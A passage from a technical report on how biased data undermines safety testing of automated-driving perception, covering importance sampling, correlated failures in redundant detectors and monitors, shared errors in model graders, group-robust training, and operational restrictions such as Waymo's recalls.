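The test frequency q cancels out, and the formula otherwise matches the one for an unrepresentative test set. Importance sampling removes the bias from the choice of tests but keeps any bias in the assumed frequencies. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased, whatever the failure rates, only if p is correct and q is above zero wherever the car can fail. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that estimates become unreliable when the tests cover the real distribution poorly, because the weights then vary widely.

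Driving logs can understate how often a scenario occurs. A fleet may drive mostly by day, for example, or save only recordings in which the driver braked hard. A log can also miss a very rare scenario by chance. If a scenario occurs on average once per million kilometres, a log of a million kilometres has a 37% chance of containing no instance of it. Engineers can still think up a scenario that is missing from the log, but they then have to guess how often it occurs.

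Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, build simulated traffic from records of ordinary driving and use importance sampling to estimate a crash rate "without bias". The estimate is unbiased for the simulated traffic, but it applies to the road only if real drivers behave like the simulated ones. The framework also assesses a car's decisions on the assumption that its other systems work properly, so a low crash rate would not show that the car's detector finds pedestrians.

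Liu and colleagues pair this test with a check of basic skills in known scenarios. They cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testers who search only for unusual situations could miss common failures.

### Rendered and real sensor data

Many simulators give the driving software the positions of other road users directly, sometimes with added errors, instead of producing images. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial self-driving truck system this way. In the simulation, a vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two guided search methods found rare failures where plain random testing found none. To estimate the failure rate, engineers also need to know how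 often each position error occurs. If they measure these errors only by day, the simulated errors will probably be too small for night driving.

Testing the detector itself requires rendered camera images or lidar points. A rendered scene may lack lens dirt, sensor noise or the glare of wet asphalt, which would make the test too easy. It may also contain artefacts that cause failures that would not occur with a real camera.

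Engineers can measure this gap by comparing the embeddings of real and rendered images, or by training a network to tell them apart. Either method may reveal a difference that doesn't affect the detector. A more direct method is to reconstruct a recorded drive in the simulator and compare which people the detector misses in each version. Equal miss rates aren't enough, because the detector may miss different people in each.

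To find out whether simulated failures recur in reality, testers can restage scenarios on a closed track with dummies, but they need to restage passes as well as failures. Suppose 100 of 10,000 simulated scenarios end in failure, and testers restage 50 failures and 50 passes chosen at random. On the track, 30 of the failures recur and five of the passes become failures. If those rates hold for all the scenarios, 60% of the 100 failures and 10% of the 9,900 passes make about 1,050 real failures, a rate of 10.5% instead of the simulated 1%. The simulator clearly underestimates the failure rate, even allowing for the uncertainty from so few restaged passes. Testers who looked only at the restaged failures might conclude that it overestimates the rate, because 20 of the 50 did not recur.

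These comparisons need real recordings or a realistic staging. But engineers most want simulation for conditions they have never recorded, such as a rare kind of snowfall, so they have nothing to compare the rendered images with. A small difference between rendered and real images on sunny days is weak evidence that the difference would also be small in snow.

### Whether proofs and simulation remove the dependence on data

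Formal proofs and simulations can free engineers from collected data for some components. For example, a proof that covers every state of a small controller needs no dataset if the equations of motion are known. Verifying perception still depends on data, through the choice of cases, the labels, the generator that produces simulated inputs, or assumptions about how often each case occurs. Reviewers may be less likely to look for the dependence in these places.

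Both methods still add evidence that ordinary testing cannot provide. A proof rules out every failure in the range of inputs it covers, including ones that a search would miss. One competition task checks whether verifiers do this reliably by including deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. A simulator can repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, and it can change the light or a pedestrian's clothing while keeping everything else the same.

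Failures are also easier to use than passes when the data is biased. A counterexample disproves a property however biased the dataset is. Engineers can reproduce and fix a simulated collision before they know how often it would happen. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose searching for failures first and running a verifier only when the search finds none. But engineers need correct frequencies and representative cases to claim that the remaining failures are rare enough.

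## Backup systems and automatic graders that make the same errors

Engineers who can't show that one detector is reliable enough often add a second one, or a monitor to catch its errors. They also use models to label and grade more data than people could check. In each case they rely on one model being right where another is wrong, which is less likely if both were trained on data with the same gaps.

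### Why engineers multiply failure rates

Suppose a car brakes if either of two detectors finds a pedestrian. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of encounters. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a miss show that a detector's miss rate is at most 1%, but showing directly that the pair's miss rate is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000. Multiplying the detectors' miss rates therefore avoids 99% of the testing, but it assumes that their misses are independent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how engineers can split a safety target between redundant channels to reduce validation effort, provided that they verify independence or account for any dependence in their statistics.

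The assumption that the detectors fail independently is false if they share a weakness. In this example, both detectors perform poorly in the same tenth of conditions, such as unlit roads, because their training data contained few such scenes.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Each detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 8% | 0.64% |
| Other | 90% | 0.22% | 0.0005% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.064% |

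The pair misses over six times as many people as the multiplication suggests. This figure still assumes that the detectors miss people independently within each row. If both detectors miss the same people in dark clothes, the joint miss rate could approach 1%.

With pₛ as the share of slice s in operation, and aₛ and bₛ as the two detectors' miss rates in it,

joint miss rate = Σ pₛaₛbₛ = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

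The covariance is positive when the detectors tend to be weak in the same slices. In this example, a correlation of only about 0.055 between their misses produces the sixfold error. Adding a third detector with the same weakness makes the error larger, because about 51 people per million would be missed by all three, compared with the one that independence predicts. But if the second detector's hard tenth were a different one, such as fog, the pair would both miss only 0.004% of people, less than half of what independence predicts.

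Conventional software has the same problem. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later research found that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were an important cause. Similarly, two teams that train different networks on the same images start with the same gaps in their training data.

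Redundancy can still be worthwhile without independence. In the example, the second detector cuts misses by a factor of about 15. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures a voting system's gain as a share of the gain expected under independence. For the two detectors, this share is about 95%, although the joint miss rate is six times the claimed rate. The measure shows whether a backup is useful, but a safety argument must be based on the joint failure rate.

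### Shared errors in object detectors

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how often several detectors make the same error. They recorded 2,000 images per camera in a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections. To compare two kinds of redundancy, they ran one network on several cameras and different networks on one camera.

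| Number of versions | Errors common to all, one network on several cameras | Errors common to all, different networks on one camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second network removed as many shared errors as adding four cameras, but the errors were still far from independent. If five detectors each got about a fifth of the objects wrong and their errors were independent, all five would fail together on about 0.03% of objects. The observed rate was 4.4%. Similar designs share more errors. Two versions of YOLO had 14.5% of errors in common, compared with 7.1% for the detectors FCOS and SSD. Given the individual error rates, either pair would have less than 4% in common if their errors were independent.

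These percentages measure the errors that no voting rule can correct, and an actual rule may do worse. Accepting every detection from any of the five networks gave a mean average precision of 0.563, below the 0.588 of the best network alone, because this rule keeps false detections as well as recovering missed objects. The study covers one simulated town, so its percentages don't apply to real roads, but older results on photographs are consistent with it. In *Detect2Rank* (2014), three combined detectors still missed most of the small objects that each missed alone, which matters for detecting children and distant pedestrians.

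### What runtime monitors catch

A runtime monitor watches a model's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response, such as slowing down. The rate of errors that get past it is the model's error rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses an error. Engineers have to measure that chance on the model's actual errors.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check the operating conditions, those that look for unusual inputs and those that look for signs of error in the model. The table gives examples of how biased data can make each kind fail.

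| Monitor | What triggers an alarm | How it can miss an error |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-conditions check | Rain or darkness beyond the stated limits | The detector is weak at night, but night is within the limits |
| Out-of-distribution detector | An input unlike the training data | A few night scenes in training make night look familiar, though they were too few to teach the detector |
| Confidence threshold | Low confidence in an output | Annotators left dimly lit people unlabelled, so the network is confident that they are background |
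| Plausibility check | An object of unlikely size, or one that vanishes between frames | The detector misses a person in every frame, so nothing vanishes |

A plausibility check can even add to the bias. If developers set its size limits using data that includes few children, the check may reject a correctly detected child as too small to be a pedestrian.

Most research on monitors has focused on out-of-distribution detectors, which check whether new inputs are similar enough to the training data. Dario and colleagues call this at best a rough proxy for model errors, because a model can handle some unusual inputs and fail on ordinary ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs are unusual, and the model errs on 80 of those and on 120 of the others. A monitor that flags only the unusual inputs, and flags all of them, does its own task perfectly but catches only 40% of the model's errors, and 84% of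 its alarms are unnecessary.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends evaluating monitors by the wrong predictions they detect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this by penalizing a monitor for each detector error it misses. The model's own confidence is also an imperfect signal, as the chest X-ray results from Hanoi showed.

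Some monitors need no training data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. Because this check doesn't need to recognize anyone, it can't repeat a detector's failure to recognize wheelchair users. But a car that stopped for everything its laser sensed on a road would hardly be usable, and telling a pedestrian from a vehicle again requires a learned model.

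### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction gives each of a model's forecasts a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. An engineer takes cases that the model did not train on, measures the error of each forecast and sorts the errors by size. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin above and below each new forecast. If a new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list, so the true value has a 90% chance of lying within the margin.

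This guarantee, called coverage, is an average over the population. If one group makes up nine-tenths of patients, the ranges can contain the true value for 95% of that group but only 45% of the other patients and still meet the 90% target.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of protein levels, cognitive test scores and other measures of Alzheimer's disease up to four years ahead. They audited 68 combinations of a high-risk subgroup, a forecasting model and a coverage target in two groups of patients. Average coverage met the target, but coverage for the high-risk subgroup fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations.

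The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to a single margin for the whole population, but the detailed results don't fit this. For one of the two models, the single margin fell more than a percentage point short in at most half of the combinations, so the count seems to include a second standard method, which calculates a separate margin for each subgroup. The table shows how both methods performed for two subgroups at a 95% target.

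| Patients | Single margin | Separate margins | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| More severe dementia | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |

Separate margins for each subgroup can fail when a subgroup is too small. For a coverage target of 95%, the method needs at least 19 patients to calculate a margin. With only five, Zhong and colleagues use the largest of the five errors, which covers a new patient with probability 5/6, or 83%. A single margin calculated from all patients has enough data, but it is too narrow for a subgroup whose forecasts have unusually large errors, and more data from the same population won't widen it.

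The corrected method pools errors from several rounds of training to enlarge each subgroup, and it can use the population's margin as a minimum. It restored coverage for nearly every high-risk subgroup, but the ranges for the two subgroups in the table became about 40% wider than with a single margin. Those two subgroups had only 45 and 40 patient visits, so individual percentages in the table could be off by ten points or more. With the single margin, coverage fell short by an average of 6.1 points across all the subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity. The average shortfall was zero across subgroups defined by age, sex, education or race, although coverage for people aged 80 or over was about five points short.

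### A threshold moved to new conditions

In their October 2026 study, Patel and Jung moved cut-offs for lidar detections between conditions. They rejected a detection if four networks' estimates of its position differed too much or if the networks' confidence in it was too low. They chose each cut-off with a method called Learn then Test, so that it had a 95% probability of meeting the limit on wrong detections. Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, this one holds only for data like those used to choose the cut-off.

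The results in rain show why the AUC, the usual quality score for a monitor, can mislead. The uncertainty score separated wrong detections from correct ones about equally well in clear weather (AUC 0.844) and in rain (0.856). Yet with the same cut-off, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame rose from 9% to 17%. The detector made more wrong detections in rain and they were spread differently over the frames, but the AUC doesn't measure either change. Rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

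Patel and Jung chose another cut-off using the nuScenes dataset, where it accepted 8% of wrong detections. On KITTI, it accepted about 25%. A separate network was trained for each dataset, so this comparison shows that a cut-off chosen for one detector may not suit another, but it leaves open what happens when the same detector is used in another country.

Some cut-offs kept wrong detections below 1% after a move, but they accepted at most 29% of the correct ones. A car could meet the 1% limit by ignoring most of the vehicles around it. A cut-off also can't restore a vehicle that the networks missed. On nuScenes, the networks found only 40% of the labelled cars before any cut-off, partly because Patel and Jung trained them for half the usual time. Patel and Jung recommend a second limit for missed objects.

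These figures again count every frame as independent. To support a 1% limit, engineers would need at least 299 independent recordings from a condition to choose a cut-off and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight.

### Models that label and grade

Developers use models to draw boxes around pedestrians, tag scenes as night or rain, and check whether another model's output is right. If the labelling model misses the same people as the detector under test, the test doesn't count those misses as errors. Tags have the same weakness, and Hüger warned about it in tags based on the detector's own boxes.

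The best measurements of such shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. This happened more often when the models came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

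A grader that makes the same errors as the model it grades can inflate the model's score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader without an answer key marks an answer correct when it matches the grader's own. The grader agrees with 55 of the correct answers, and on 15 questions both are wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 of those 15, the grader accepts 60 answers in total, so the estimated accuracy equals the true 60%. If they give the same wrong answer on 9, the estimate rises to 64%. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

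Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models similar to themselves. They needed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

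The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer. Nine graders then marked free-text answers from 39 models. Every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the effect remained with accuracy controlled for. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models also made more similar errors. The grading results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

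Newer graders still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a grader that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. In the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of verdicts from three current language models matched Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful human labels or unstated marking conventions, but the agreement also limited the benefit of a backup. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

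These percentages don't transfer to perception, because a pedestrian detector doesn't choose between four written answers, and its most dangerous error is to output nothing. Perception models do share errors, though. The simulator study found shared errors between detectors, and the ResNet-50 copies trained by D'Amour and colleagues often gave the same wrong answer on unusual photographs. The language-model results are most relevant where a vision-language model tags scenes or grades driving decisions. Whether better detectors also make more similar errors would have to be measured separately.

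### Different sensors and different data

A backup helps most if it fails in different conditions from the main system. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar still measures distances correctly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. Coverage can also differ by direction. For example, a car may have three sensors facing forward but only one that can detect a cyclist beside it.

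*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the shared causes of poor performance but not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a calibration fault, which shifts the measured positions while each sensor appears healthy. A software delay can also corrupt the data before the system combines them.

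Shared labels are another common cause. If annotators mark pedestrians only in camera images and developers also train the lidar network on those labels, that network learns to ignore people the annotators couldn't see, even when the lidar recorded them clearly. Developers who want independent errors therefore need to separate the recordings and labels as well as the sensors.

### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

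Engineers can use automatic labels without accepting their bias if people check a random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let f(x) be 1 if the automatic grader reports a miss in scene x and 0 otherwise, and let y be the verdict of people who annotate the scene from scratch. With N automatically graded scenes and a separate random sample of n scenes that people also check,

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

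The first sum runs over the N scenes and gives the automatic result. The second runs over the n checked scenes and measures the grader's average error. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(variance of f / N + variance of (y − f) / n).

Suppose the detector misses someone in 5% of scenes. The table compares two graders on 100,000 scenes, with 1,000 human checks and no false reports of misses.

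| | Grader shares most of the detector's errors | Grader shares few of them |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic result | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Correction from human checks | +3.0 points | +0.5 points |
| Corrected estimate | 5.0% ± 1.1 points | 5.0% ± 0.5 points |

The 1,000 human checks alone would give an estimate of 5.0% ± 1.4 points. The correction removes the bias in both cases, but only the grader with different errors saves much work. Its corrected estimate is as precise as one from almost 9,000 human checks, compared with about 1,600 for the other grader. Shared errors therefore make automatic grading less useful even when engineers correct for them.

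The formula assumes that the human verdicts are right, although annotators also overlook people. It requires the checked scenes to be a random sample of the same pool, and the result applies to operation only if that pool represents operating conditions. A random sample contains few examples of a rare condition, so engineers need to draw a separate sample and calculate a separate correction for it.

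A correction for one detector may be wrong for the next if the new detector shares more errors with the grader. Kim and colleagues therefore advise calibrating each pair of model and grader on true labels. Developers who retrain a detector should repeat the human checks before they compare it with the old version.

### Measuring joint failures

Engineers can also test the independence assumption by running both detectors on the same scenes. In the earlier example, the first detector would miss about 100 people in 10,000 random encounters. If the misses were independent, the second detector would miss about one of these 100, but with the shared weakness it misses about six. This comparison can reveal dependence long before engineers have enough data to establish the joint miss rate.

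Testing in hard conditions reveals joint misses even faster. In the hard tenth of the example, both detectors miss the same person in 0.64% of encounters, so 500 independent encounters have a 96% chance of producing at least one joint miss. If engineers don't know which conditions are hard, they can look for slices where either detector does badly and test the pair there. They can test a monitor in the same way, by collecting the detector's errors and counting how many raise no alarm.

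The labels for these tests must come from neither detector, because its boxes would omit anyone whom both detectors missed.

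## Reducing bias in training and in operation

When testers find a slice of the data on which a detector does badly, whether from a list of conditions or through slice discovery, developers can retrain the detector with more weight on that slice. Engineers can also leave the detector unchanged and limit the harm in operation, for example by keeping the car off unlit roads.

### Collecting and reweighting rare cases

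The most direct fix is to collect more examples from the slices where the model is weak. If several slices are weak, developers must decide how to divide the effort. Making every group the same size may not equalize accuracy, because a model may need far more images of one group than of another to reach the same accuracy. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) works out which additions would most raise the average of the group accuracies. After 15 steps, this gave higher accuracy on the worst group than equal allocation did, for every dataset and setting tested. Developers of a car would also have to consider how hard each kind of data is to collect, since an hour of night driving is much easier to arrange than 50 encounters with wheelchair users in the rain.

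If developers can't collect more rare cases, they can give the existing ones more influence on training. Resampling shows these cases to the network more often, while reweighting gives their errors more weight in the loss function. Both methods require each case to be labeled by group.

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for comparing these methods, has pictures of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 are in the largest group and only 56 are in the smallest, water birds on land. For the groups to count equally, each image in the smallest group needs 62 times the weight of one in the largest. The network is still learning from the same 56 images, though, and may memorize them. Developers can instead discard images until every group has 56, but that leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the data.

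Giving rare cases extra weight in training can also cause new errors on common cases. Suppose one kind of dark shape beside the road is a person one time in ten. A network that minimizes its average error will classify the shape as background. If developers give each such person 20 times the weight, the network will classify the shape as a person and be wrong nine times in ten. That may be the right choice for safety, but the car will often brake for shadows.

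Some methods don't need group labels. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, mentions methods that give more weight to training cases with a high loss, which often belong to rare groups. But mislabelled cases also have a high loss. Suppose a training set of 10,000 images includes 100 from a rare group, and the model misclassifies 40 of them. Suppose it also correctly classifies 200 other images that are mislabelled. If it makes no other errors, 200 of the 240 images that receive extra weight (83%) are mislabelled.

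### Minimizing the largest group loss

In ordinary reweighting, developers fix the weights before training. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes them along the way. As *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) defines it, the aim is to find the model f that minimizes

the largest Lₛ(f) over all groups s

where Lₛ(f) is the model's expected loss on group s. As with a maximum miss rate for every slice, a low value for the worst group keeps the average low for any mix of the groups.

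The training procedure gives each group a weight λₛ, with the weights adding up to one. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) defines the objective for patient groups as finding the model that minimizes the largest possible value of Σ λₛLₛ, where Lₛ is the loss for group s. A common procedure multiplies each weight by exp(ηLₛ), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose η is 0.1 and the loss is 0.2 for common cases and 1.0 for rare ones. If the weights start equal, they become 48% for common cases and 52% for rare ones after one step. After 20 steps with unchanged losses, the rare cases would have 83% of the weight. As the model improves on the rare cases, the weights shift more slowly.

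The procedure controls only the loss on the training cases. A large network can fit all 56 water birds on land perfectly, which makes its worst training loss almost zero, and still fail on new ones. The 2019 paper therefore stresses regularization, a family of techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

The National Academies also warn that a single model built to withstand every change may become extremely conservative and perform poorly. They suggest combining several models or switching between them as conditions change. For example, a car could use one detector by day and another at night, though it would have to switch at the right moment.

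### What comparisons of training methods found

The gain from group DRO can be large. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which the data changed between training and testing. Ordinary training reached 55% accuracy on average but only 8% on the worst group, which group DRO raised to 56%. The paper's own variant reached 61% on the worst group, though the spread between runs was about as large as this further gain. The variant's average accuracy was 71.5%, well above that of ordinary training, so protecting the worst group doesn't always lower the average, particularly if groups that were rare in training are common in operation. But a model that is wrong on nearly 40% of its worst group would still be far from safe.

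The broadest comparison is *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. It distinguished four ways training data can differ from the data a model receives in use.

| Difference | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Nearly everyone in the training images is on a marked crossing |
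| Attribute imbalance | Few training images show night scenes |
| Class imbalance | The images show many cars but few cyclists |
| Unseen attribute | No training image shows snow |

The methods improved performance on weak groups for some of these differences but not for others. Weighting cannot fix a missing group, as in NICO++, one of the 12 datasets, because the group has no examples to weight. Yang and colleagues also found a trade-off between accuracy on the worst group and other measures, including worst-case precision, so a developer who reports only worst-group accuracy may overlook a rise in false alarms.

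Many methods that train without group labels still need them in the tuning set, where developers use them to choose between versions of the model. *ProME* (2026), for example, infers groups during training but relies on known groups in its tuning data. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the version with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well without group labels. This approach is less promising for finding weaknesses within a class, because a detector that often misses children can still score well on pedestrians overall.

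Group methods mainly protect against changes in group sizes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed what the smallest group contained, for instance by altering the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy then fell notably for most existing methods. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it dropped by about 34.7% for one method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data. Similarly, a detector trained on extra images of people in manual wheelchairs may still miss people in electric ones.

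### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer weights the features from earlier layers and combines them into a score. A pedestrian detector that relies on the stripes of a crossing may also have a feature for legs but give it too little weight. Developers can adjust these weights by refitting only the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of people on and off crossings.

Retraining only a network's last layer, on a small set of images balanced across groups, takes far fewer images than full training. In ResNet-50, the last layer for a choice between two classes has about 4,000 of the network's more than 23 million parameters. Developers need to know the groups only for the images in the balanced set. Yang and colleagues included this method among the 20 they compared. It can only rebalance features the network already has. If the earlier layers produce the same values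 for a person in dark clothes and for an empty road, no choice of weights in the last layer can separate them.

Developers can also start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from broad and mostly unlabelled data. Sathyam and Li (2025), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, expect such models to cope better with rare situations than detectors trained for a single task. Developers still have to test this expectation slice by slice, because even a vast collection of images can contain very few wheelchair users on unlit roads.

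### Synthetic cases

Simulators and image generators can supply training cases that a fleet rarely records. The National Academies list both among the ways to meet a data specification, and add that developers can design training data to break a spurious correlation they anticipate. For example, if a model might learn to associate pedestrians with crossings, developers could render thousands of people on roads without crossings.

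Rendered images can also introduce a shortcut. Suppose a training set has 100 real wheelchair users and 5,000 rendered ones, while every image without a wheelchair user is real. A network can then find 98% of the wheelchair users by recognizing rendered images, much as the pneumonia model could use the hospital. To prevent this, developers should use the same software to render scenes without wheelchair users, so that the proportion of rendered images is the same in both groups. They also need real wheelchair users in the test set, because a network that relies on the shortcut could still score well on rendered ones.

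### New test data for a repaired model

Engineers can't judge a repair by retesting only the failures that prompted it. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and developers retrain it, changing only the random seed. The new version also has a true miss rate of 10%, but it misses somewhat different people, so it will detect some of the original 100 and appear to have improved.

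| | Missed by the old version | Found by the old version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the new version | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If engineers rerun only the 100 failures, they will conclude that they fixed 40% of them, even though the detector is no better. If they also add those 100 images to the training set, nearly all the failures may disappear while the miss rate on new people stays at 10%.

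Rerunning the whole test would expose the useless repair in this example. But if engineers studied the detector's failures on that test to decide which images to collect, they have used the test set as a tuning set. They may have noticed that many of the people it missed stood near bus stops, and so collected more images of bus stops, when the detector's real weakness is dark clothing. The old test would then overstate the improvement.

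Engineers can still use the old failures to reject a repair, since a new version that keeps missing the same people has not solved the problem. To show that a repair works, they need new, independent cases from the same slice. If each round takes 300 encounters, enough to support a claim that the system misses at most 1%, five rounds of repair use 1,500. Engineers who expect several rounds can collect the cases in advance, seal them in batches and open one batch per round.

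### How later changes restore a bias

A detector corrected for bias may become biased again when developers update it. Suppose they trained it on 10,000 pedestrians, 2,000 of them rare cases collected on purpose. Over the next year, the fleet adds 90,000 pedestrians from ordinary driving, of whom 1% are rare cases. The rare share of the training data falls from 20% to 2.9%. If developers don't give the rare cases more weight in training to compensate, the next version may lose much of the improvement, and the average test score will hardly change.

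Developers also compress a model to fit the computer in a car, which has limited memory and little time to process each image. Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little, and quantization stores the remaining ones with fewer digits. Hooker and colleagues reported in 2020 that image networks could keep their average accuracy after compression while becoming less accurate on rare groups.

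In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Sathyam and Li describe versions in which the teacher labels unlabelled images. If the teacher misses people in dark clothes, the student learns to treat them as background. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests for each slice with the student running on the car's hardware, even if the teacher has already passed.

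### Restricting use

While developers fix the system, the company can stop using it in conditions where it performs poorly. This requires the car or its operator to recognize those conditions. The detector described earlier misses 20% of people in dark clothes on unlit roads. Avoiding half of all encounters with such people would lower its overall miss rate from 2.9% to 2.0%, and avoiding 90% of them would lower it to 1.2%.

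Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, used such a restriction in 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at more times and places with a high risk of flooding. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the restriction as an interim remedy. Weather and map data can't be used to predict flooding from a burst water pipe, so Waymo still needs to fix how its cars respond to water.

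Restrictions also have to last until the repair works. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA described software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, partly because cars had entered closed freeway lanes.

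### Adding a sensor

Engineers who don't want to give up night driving can add a sensor that works in the dark, such as a thermal camera. The added sensor needs training data recorded at night too. If developers train one network on both sensors with mostly daytime recordings, the ordinary camera image will usually be enough to find everyone, so the network may learn to give the thermal image little weight. Sathyam and Li say perception models should be designed to perform steadily in varying light and weather, and when a sensor partly fails. Engineers can test whether a model does so by blocking each sensor in turn and measuring the miss rate at night.

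### Declining uncertain cases

A system can also hand a case to a person when its confidence is low. This usually raises average accuracy on the remaining cases, but Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

To see when this happens, we can give each case a score. The score is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size is the model's confidence. In the table, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are 1 for common cases, 0.25 for difficult ones and −0.25 for cases in which a shortcut misleads the model. The system hands over every case with a confidence below 1.

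| Cases | Accuracy if the model answers all | Share it still answers | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers per 100 cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 84% | 52% | 96% | 16 and 2 |
| Difficult | 60% | 33% | 68% | 40 and 11 |
| Misled by a shortcut | 40% | 33% | 32% | 60 and 23 |

The gap in accuracy between the common cases and those with the shortcut grows from 44 to 64 points. When a shortcut misleads a model, the model is often more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a confidence threshold removes a larger share of the right ones. A group can gain accuracy, as the difficult cases do here, and still fall further behind if another group gains more.

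Declining may still be worthwhile because the number of wrong answers falls in every group, as the last column shows. If doctors decide the remaining cases well, patients in every group benefit. To judge such a system, testers have to count the model's and the doctors' errors together for each group. They should also count delays, because the model hands over two-thirds of the difficult cases but fewer than half of the common ones.

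Referring uncertain cases to a human has narrower uses in driving. A detector that confidently mistakes a person for background will not refer the case, and no human can respond in the second before a collision. A human can help only when the car has stopped or has time to stop.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this law in Austin. The case shows how problems emerge in operation and how hard it is to tell whether a fix has worked.

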